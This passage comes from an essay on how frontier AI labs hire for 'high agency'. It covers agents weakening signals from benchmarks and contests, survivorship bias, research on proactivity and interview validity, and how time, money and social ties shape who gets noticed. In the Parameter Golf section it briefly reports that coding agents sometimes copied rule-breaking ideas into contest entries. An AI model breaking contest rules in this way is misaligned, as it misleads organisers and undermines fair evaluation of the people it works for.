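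AI agents are a bigger problem for anyone relying on this signal. In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* found that leading models struggled to reproduce known NanoGPT records even with detailed hints. Agents have improved quickly since then. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), two agents spent two weeks on the contest's optimiser track, which counts training steps instead of minutes. They carried out about 10,000 runs, and the better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human baseline of 2,990.

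Prime Intellect's later experiment, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, tested 18 models without internet access. The best, Claude Fable 5, cut the number of steps from a baseline of 3,290 to 2,726, closing about 82% of the gap to the human record of 2,600. None of the models produced a fundamentally new method. A small improvement on this leaderboard is therefore a much weaker hiring signal than it was in 2024, though an invention as original as Muon would still be impressive.

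In the earlier invented example, 60 strong candidates and 27 weaker ones could produce an impressive project. Suppose agents let 90 of the strong candidates and 450 of the weaker ones produce one. The share of impressive projects that come from strong candidates falls from 69% to about 17%, even though the projects look as good as before.

OpenAI held a contest called Parameter Golf partly to find talent. Entrants tried to build the best language model that would fit in 16 megabytes and train within ten minutes on eight GPUs. The Decoder's *OpenAI turns model compression into a talent hunt* reported that top performers might get job interviews and that the company planned to hire a small group of junior researchers. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* says that more than 1,000 people made over 2,000 submissions in eight weeks, and that the vast majority mentioned using coding agents.

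Many entries were small changes to whatever was already winning. Agents sometimes copied ideas that broke the rules, and on busy days OpenAI received so many submissions that it built a bot to flag the ones that needed human review. OpenAI still thought the contest could reveal exceptional taste and persistence. It may well be right about the very best entries, but they took more work to find.

Anthropic has had similar trouble with its interviews. Claude Opus 4 beat almost all human candidates on Hume's test within the time limit, and Claude Opus 4.5 later matched the best of them. Hume replaced the task with unusual programming puzzles that Opus 4.5 couldn't solve, though he regretted that they were less like the real job. TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026) reports that the engineering manager Felix Rieseberg dropped the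 coding interview for his own team in October 2026. He hasn't settled on a replacement, but now looks through portfolios for small prototypes that show taste and careful thinking.

Rieseberg's solution gives public work more weight just as AI is making it harder to interpret. It might be better to watch a candidate build something with an agent, as one Google engineer suggested to him, because the interviewer can see which decisions the person makes. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) takes the opposite approach for most tests, telling candidates not to use AI in live interviews or take-home tasks unless the company says they may.

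### What the success stories leave out

Petersson told Fortune that "anyone can compete" if they put themselves in the right situations, but the people who say this are nearly always the ones who got the job. Judging a strategy only by the people it worked for is survivorship bias, and it can make a strategy that usually fails look reliable.

Suppose that 10,000 high-agency outsiders try to join frontier labs in one year, and that the labs hire 20 of them and no other outsiders. These numbers are invented. Anyone who interviewed all 20 hires would correctly conclude that high agency was essential, but 99.8% of the outsiders who had it weren't hired.

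Suppose that only 100 of the 10,000 had also done world-class work on a subject the labs cared about, and that all 20 hires came from this group. People in the group then had a one in five chance of a job, and everyone else had none. The 20 hires could give the same honest account of their initiative whether or not this was true, so to find out what made the difference, we would need to hear from people who weren't hired.

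Real figures on success rates are scarce. Anthropic hired dozens of the 1,000 or more people who completed Hume's test, which suggests a success rate of a few per cent. By the time of his interview, Nanda had mentored about 50 people over four years, and by his interviewer's count, seven were doing important work at frontier AI companies. That is about one in seven among people who had already persuaded a prominent researcher to mentor them, although some presumably wanted other jobs. Lambert recommends open-source contributions as a way to get hired but calls success "remarkably rare", because most people lack the hardware or give up too soon.

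### How well initiative predicts performance

Psychologists have studied whether agency makes people good at their jobs, which is a separate question from whether it gets them hired. They use two concepts close to high agency, though neither requires much skill. "Proactive personality" is a general tendency to change one's circumstances, and "personal initiative" covers self-starting and persistent behaviour at work.

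Tornau and Frese (2013) pooled many studies in *Construct clean-up in proactivity research* and found that proactive people tend to perform better. Estimates in this field mostly put the correlation with job performance between about 0.2 and 0.4, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. At 0.3, a person in the top half for initiative has roughly a 60% chance of being in the top half for performance, compared with 50% if initiative made no difference. That is useful to an employer who hires many people, but the employer could still easily misjudge any one of them.

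The figure may overstate the link between initiative and performance in some studies, since the same supervisor often rates both. A supervisor who likes someone will probably score them well on each. Applicants also have a stronger reason than existing employees to exaggerate how proactive they are.

*Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett and colleagues, 2022) compared the methods employers use to choose people. Structured interviews predicted later performance best, with an average correlation of 0.42. Work samples, which ask candidates to do a piece of the job, reached 0.33, and unstructured interviews 0.19. By the same calculation as before, a candidate in the top half on a structured interview has about a 64% chance of being in the top half for performance, compared with 61% for a work sample and 56% for an unstructured interview.

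The State of AI, a website, attributes nearly all of the advantage of structured interviews to standardisation, which means asking everyone the same questions in the same order and scoring the answers on a fixed scale. A lab hiring for agency would probably do better to ask every candidate about the same kind of situation than to let interviewers decide who seems driven. Anthropic's culture interview is loosely scripted, so it may lose some of this advantage.

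These averages come from many occupations, and frontier AI research is an unusual one. Hume says his test "proved predictive", citing a candidate who scored far above everyone else and soon found a way around a fault that was blocking a model's launch. One excellent hire is encouraging but doesn't establish a correlation. Anthropic can compare scores with performance only among the people it hired, so it doesn't know how many of those it turned down would have done just as well.

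## Whether the emphasis on agency favours the already privileged

A lab misses people who never made anything for it to notice. Critics of "high agency" suspect that many of these people are poor, short of time, or unlike the lab's existing staff. They make three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that showing agency takes time and money, that people judge the same behaviour differently depending on who does it, and that finding candidates informally rewards self-promotion and resemblance to insiders.

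### The cost of showing initiative

Bricken raised the cost himself when he told Patel that he was "very privileged" to have a safety net.

A safety net makes failure less damaging. If Bricken's unsupervised paper had come to nothing, he would have lost some months of graduate school. A student supporting relatives might have had just as much initiative but sensibly kept to the normal programme. An employer would see initiative only in the student who took the risk.

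Douglas mostly gave up time. He did 40 to 44 hours of unpaid research a week by working four hours a night and on weekends, or 32 to 36 hours if he took Saturday and Sunday nights off. Either is close to a second full-time job on top of his job at McKinsey. Anthropic now pays its research fellows $3,850 for a 40-hour week, and at that rate his hours would be worth roughly $3,100 to $4,200 a week.

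He had a salary and Google lent him the hardware, so he didn't have to be rich to do this, but he did need his evenings and weekends free. A parent of young children couldn't have kept that schedule, and neither could most people with a chronic illness or a second job.

In the earlier invented example, 60 of 100 strong candidates produced an impressive project. Suppose that 50 of the 100 have savings and free evenings, and the other 50 are equally able but have neither. If 45 of the first group produce a project but only 15 of the second do, the lab's success rate doesn't change, because about 69% of the impressive projects still come from strong candidates. But three quarters of the strong candidates it finds now have savings and free evenings. A hiring signal can therefore be accurate about the people it picks out and still miss most of the good candidates who are poor or busy, and the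 lab would have no reason to notice.

Coding agents have added a direct expense for candidates. LeadDev's *Your interview questions assume candidates can afford Claude Code Max* (2026) reports that James Lowman, an engineering team lead at the trade infrastructure company Starboard, used to ask candidates about the last three Claude Code skills (sets of reusable instructions for the agent) they had written. A student applying for an internship said they had written none because they couldn't afford anything beyond the free tools. James Rowe, an engineering manager who had recently been between jobs, was spending $100 a month on coding agents because every interviewer expected him to be good with them.

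Matthew Sharp, who studies digital divides at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told LeadDev that this gap is self-reinforcing. People who can afford to experiment early learn to delegate better, which makes them easier to hire, and a job then gives them more access. The article is about software companies in general, but the problem probably affects the labs too. Most entrants to OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest used coding agents, and someone who can run better agents for longer has an advantage in such a contest.

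Employers can fix unequal access to tools fairly easily by giving every candidate the same ones. Starboard now does this by inviting candidates to work with the team for a day. Differences in free time are harder to fix. Peter O'Connor, a director at Stack Overflow, worries that a long take-home assignment would rule out a brilliant engineer who is a single parent with a full-time job.

However, the test that Hume designed for Anthropic took four hours, as long as Douglas spent on research in one weeknight. Many people who could never do 32 hours of unpaid research a week could find four hours once. For them, a set test is much fairer than a search for impressive side projects. Rieseberg's decision to replace the coding interview with a look at portfolios may therefore disadvantage busy applicants, even if he learns more about their taste.

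### Who can use the paid places

Labs can also pay people while they prove themselves. Google Brain, which later became part of Google DeepMind, ran a residency that Douglas called "astonishingly effective" at finding good people without a strong background in machine learning. If he is right, such programmes benefit the lab as well as the people it admits.

The Anthropic Fellows Program offers four months of full-time research with a mentor from the company. University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* lists the weekly stipend as $3,850, £2,310 or 4,300 Canadian dollars, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. Over the four months, a US fellow receives roughly $67,000 in pay and $60,000 in computing, which very few outsiders could afford themselves. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) reports that applicants need no publications or machine learning experience.

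In previous cohorts, Anthropic made full-time offers to between 25% and 50% of the fellows. Those odds are high, but they apply only to people who already have a place. If the programme accepted one applicant in 50 (an invented figure), an applicant's chance of a full-time offer would be between 0.5% and 1%.

The programme removes much of the financial risk but leaves other barriers. Fellows must live in the US, the UK or Canada and already have the right to work there, because Anthropic can't currently sponsor their visas. That excludes most of the world's population, however driven they are. The company also checks references and sets technical assessments, so applicants need someone to vouch for them and must have had a chance to learn the skills. Leaving a secure job for four months of good pay is still risky when there is no guarantee of a job afterwards.

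Some of the newer positions pay more and have stricter requirements. In late 2026 Anthropic advertised a residency at the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year for professors, technical founders and senior engineers who want to move into AI. It doesn't require a background in machine learning, but the usual hiring process would be unlikely to overlook such people. Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, which pays $100,000 to $167,000 for four months, is for people who are comfortable in a "high-agency atmosphere" and who also have a PhD, are finishing one, or have equivalent research experience.

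Anthropic's largest programme for people without degrees, Claude Corps, places its members at nonprofits. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic is spending $150M to embed 1,000 AI fellows inside nonprofits*, reports that the 1,000 members will each earn $85,000 for a year's work. The programme is a good opportunity but not an obvious way into a research team.

### How people judge the same behaviour

Greenaway argues that high-agency behaviour is often "an act of privilege", because it depends on trusting that others will react well when you challenge how things are done. The same behaviour gets one person a reputation as a "game changer" and another called a "troublemaker". People already associate agency with men, white people and the well-off. Greenaway therefore warns the mostly male tech industry against selecting staff for a gendered trait.

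Greenaway's article is a short overview of the psychology and doesn't examine any AI lab. The best-known experiments on this kind of double standard concern women. In *Prescriptive Gender Stereotypes and Backlash Toward Agentic Women* (2001), Laurie Rudman and Peter Glick asked Rutgers University students to make hiring decisions for a managerial job. Some students saw a traditionally masculine job description, and others saw a "feminised" one that put more weight on getting on with people. The applicants were men and women who came across as either purely agentic or both agentic and warm. For the feminised job, the students discriminated against the purely agentic woman because they thought she wasn't nice enough, but they didn't discriminate against agentic women who were also warm.

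OpenAI and Anthropic ask for agency together with low ego and teamwork, which is uncomfortably close to the experimental condition in which the agentic woman lost out. But the experiment is 25 years old, and students choosing a hypothetical manager had much less information than a lab interviewer who has seen a candidate's code. If the effect does carry over to lab interviews, a woman could probably avoid the penalty by being noticeably warm while describing her achievements, but a man in the same interview wouldn't face this extra demand.

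Class may affect how much agency people feel they have. Michael Kraus, Paul Piff and Dacher Keltner reported four studies of perceived social rank in *Social Class, Sense of Control, and Social Explanation* (2009). People who ranked themselves lower felt less control over their lives and were more likely to explain events by circumstances than by the character of the people involved. The pattern held regardless of ethnicity, politics and objective measures of status.

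The studies didn't test hiring, but this could matter in an interview. Someone who sees their life this way might describe how colleagues and good timing helped them past an obstacle, while a more privileged candidate might credit their own determination for a very similar experience. An interviewer listening for agency would probably prefer the story about determination. Not everyone credits only their own determination. Douglas and Bricken both talked readily about luck, though they already had their jobs when they did.

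In the fourth study, giving people a stronger sense of control narrowed the class difference in how they explained events. This fits the view of Cate Hall, a former lawyer who has written a book on agency and thinks people can learn it. Hall defines agency in *Can You Just Do Things?* as the capacity to see and act on all the freedom that life offers. By this definition, she had little agency until she was about 30, even though she had already graduated from Yale Law School and held several prestigious jobs.

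Hall lists three experiences that reliably make people more agentic: psychedelic drugs, desperation, and spending time with agentic people. She learned a lot from a couple of unusually agentic colleagues at a previous job. Growing up, she knew nobody who did remarkable things, and she thinks she might have been bolder if she had. She and her husband have also taken turns as the "financial anchor" while the other worked out what to do next, and she once spent nine months unsure where to take her career.

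Hall gives good reasons to think that agency isn't fixed at birth, but her account also suggests that some people get much better chances to learn it. Douglas had one such chance in fencing. He told Patel that his best world ranking was about 42nd, and that this taught him how far very hard work could take him. Plenty of people never get to try anything at that level, and they may reasonably be less confident that extreme effort will succeed.

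### Self-promotion and resemblance to insiders

For *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (2012), Lauren Rivera interviewed 120 people who hired for elite American investment banks, law firms and consultancies, and observed one firm's recruiting from the inside. She found that they looked for candidates who shared their leisure interests, experiences and style of presenting themselves. More than half said cultural fit was the most important criterion at the interview stage, and it often outweighed concerns about productivity.

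Rivera didn't study AI labs, which test technical skill much more directly than a bank or law firm does. That should leave interviewers less room to favour people who share their hobbies. The stage before the interview is more exposed to this bias, because nobody sets criteria for which strangers a researcher notices online or talks to at a conference. Bradbury, for example, noticed Douglas because Douglas was asking the questions that interested Bradbury.

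The resemblance was useful evidence in that case because the questions were about the work. Patel's trust in people with excellent taste makes sense when it rests on technical interests, but much less when it rests on shared manners or friends. A busy researcher may find it hard to tell which of these made a candidate seem impressive.

Living in the right place probably also helps. jasmi.news' *are you high-agency or an NPC?* describes founders, investors and early lab employees in San Francisco all going to the same saunas, house parties and coffee shops. (An NPC, or non-player character, is a background figure in a video game, and locals use the term for someone with no agency.) The essay is one writer's impression, but someone in that world has many more chances to meet an inside advocate than an equally good programmer in a small town. The essay also describes a local belief that adaptability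 lets you win "no matter who you are and what you start with", which is hard to reconcile with how much the social circle seems to matter.

Sam Kriss made the harshest case against self-promotion in a 2026 article for Harper's. Slashdot's *Silicon Valley's Ideas Mocked Over Penchant for Favoring Young Entrepreneurs with 'Agency'* quotes his complaint that some of the world's richest people were "no longer rewarding people for having any particular skills". Kriss wrote about Eric Zhu, who took business calls in his school bathroom and built a $20 million venture fund as a teenager. He also wrote about Donald Boat, an online personality who got Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to buy him a gaming computer. Other people then gave Boat things, apparently because Altman had.

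Kriss was writing about founders, investors and online fame. The closest link to a frontier lab is Altman's gift, which was not a job offer. The criticism fits poorly with the best-documented lab hires, since anyone with the right hardware could check Jordan's speedrun records, and Boehm's guide was useful whether or not he was good at promoting it. But public work only helps a candidate if someone sees it, so people who hate posting online or have no time for it will get less credit for equally good code.

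*All the Worst People Seem to Want to Be ‘High Agency’* (Haigney, 2026) is also about Silicon Valley and the wider culture. Its only direct link to a lab is Altman, who put "become high agency" first when asked which skills to develop in the age of AI. Haigney recalls that when she was in college a decade ago, people talked, "perhaps to a fault", about how things were "structural", and she contrasts this with the individualism of "high agency". Someone who explains success entirely by agency will tend to overlook the safety nets and free evenings that made it possible.

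One of Haigney's examples of supposedly high-agency behaviour is getting into a prestigious college and deciding not to go. Only someone the college admitted can make that choice, so an employer who admires it is still relying on the college's admissions decision.

Hall replied to Haigney in Useful Fictions' *Agency is for sociopaths* by comparing agency to physical strength, which bad people can misuse but good people should still want. She thinks well-meaning people are too timid and would do more good with some of ruthless people's courage. This is a fair answer to the complaint that agency has no moral purpose, but not to the complaint about privilege, because people also differ in how much time and money they have to build strength.

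Standard interviews are a better reply to the worry that hiring favours insiders. Douglas defended them to Patel as "debiasing", and they do give a candidate with no friends at the company a chance to outperform one with several, although paid coaching reduces this benefit. But they only help people who get an interview. Hume's take-home test did more for outsiders, because people could ask to take it without knowing anyone at the company.

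### Whether degrees would be any fairer

If labs stopped looking for agency, they would probably rely more on degrees and previous employers, which also favour privileged people. *Diversifying Society's Leaders?* (Raj Chetty, David Deming and John Friedman, 2023) found that children from the richest 1% of families were more than twice as likely to attend one of 12 highly selective American colleges (the Ivy League, Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford) as middle-class children with the same test scores. A PhD also means living on a modest stipend for years, though universities usually pay doctoral students something, whereas Douglas was unpaid for the work he did on nights and weekends.

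Hiring for agency has let in people whom a strict degree requirement would have kept out, including Olah, Petersson and Douglas's colleague Enrique. Douglas and Bricken, the two most famous examples, are less persuasive evidence of this. Douglas had a degree and a job at McKinsey, and Bricken had been to Duke, one of the 12 colleges in Chetty's study, and had a place at graduate school. They were outsiders to machine learning, but a conventional employer would gladly have interviewed either of them.

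The same problem affects Anthropic's statement that about half its technical staff had no earlier experience in machine learning. That half could include self-taught programmers from poor families as well as physics professors whose parents were professors. No frontier lab appears to publish figures on its employees' family income or their parents' education, so outsiders can't tell whether hiring for agency has made the staff more or less privileged than hiring by degree would have. A lab could learn a good deal by asking new employees about their family backgrounds and comparing those it noticed through public work with those who came through referrals, fellowships and open tests.
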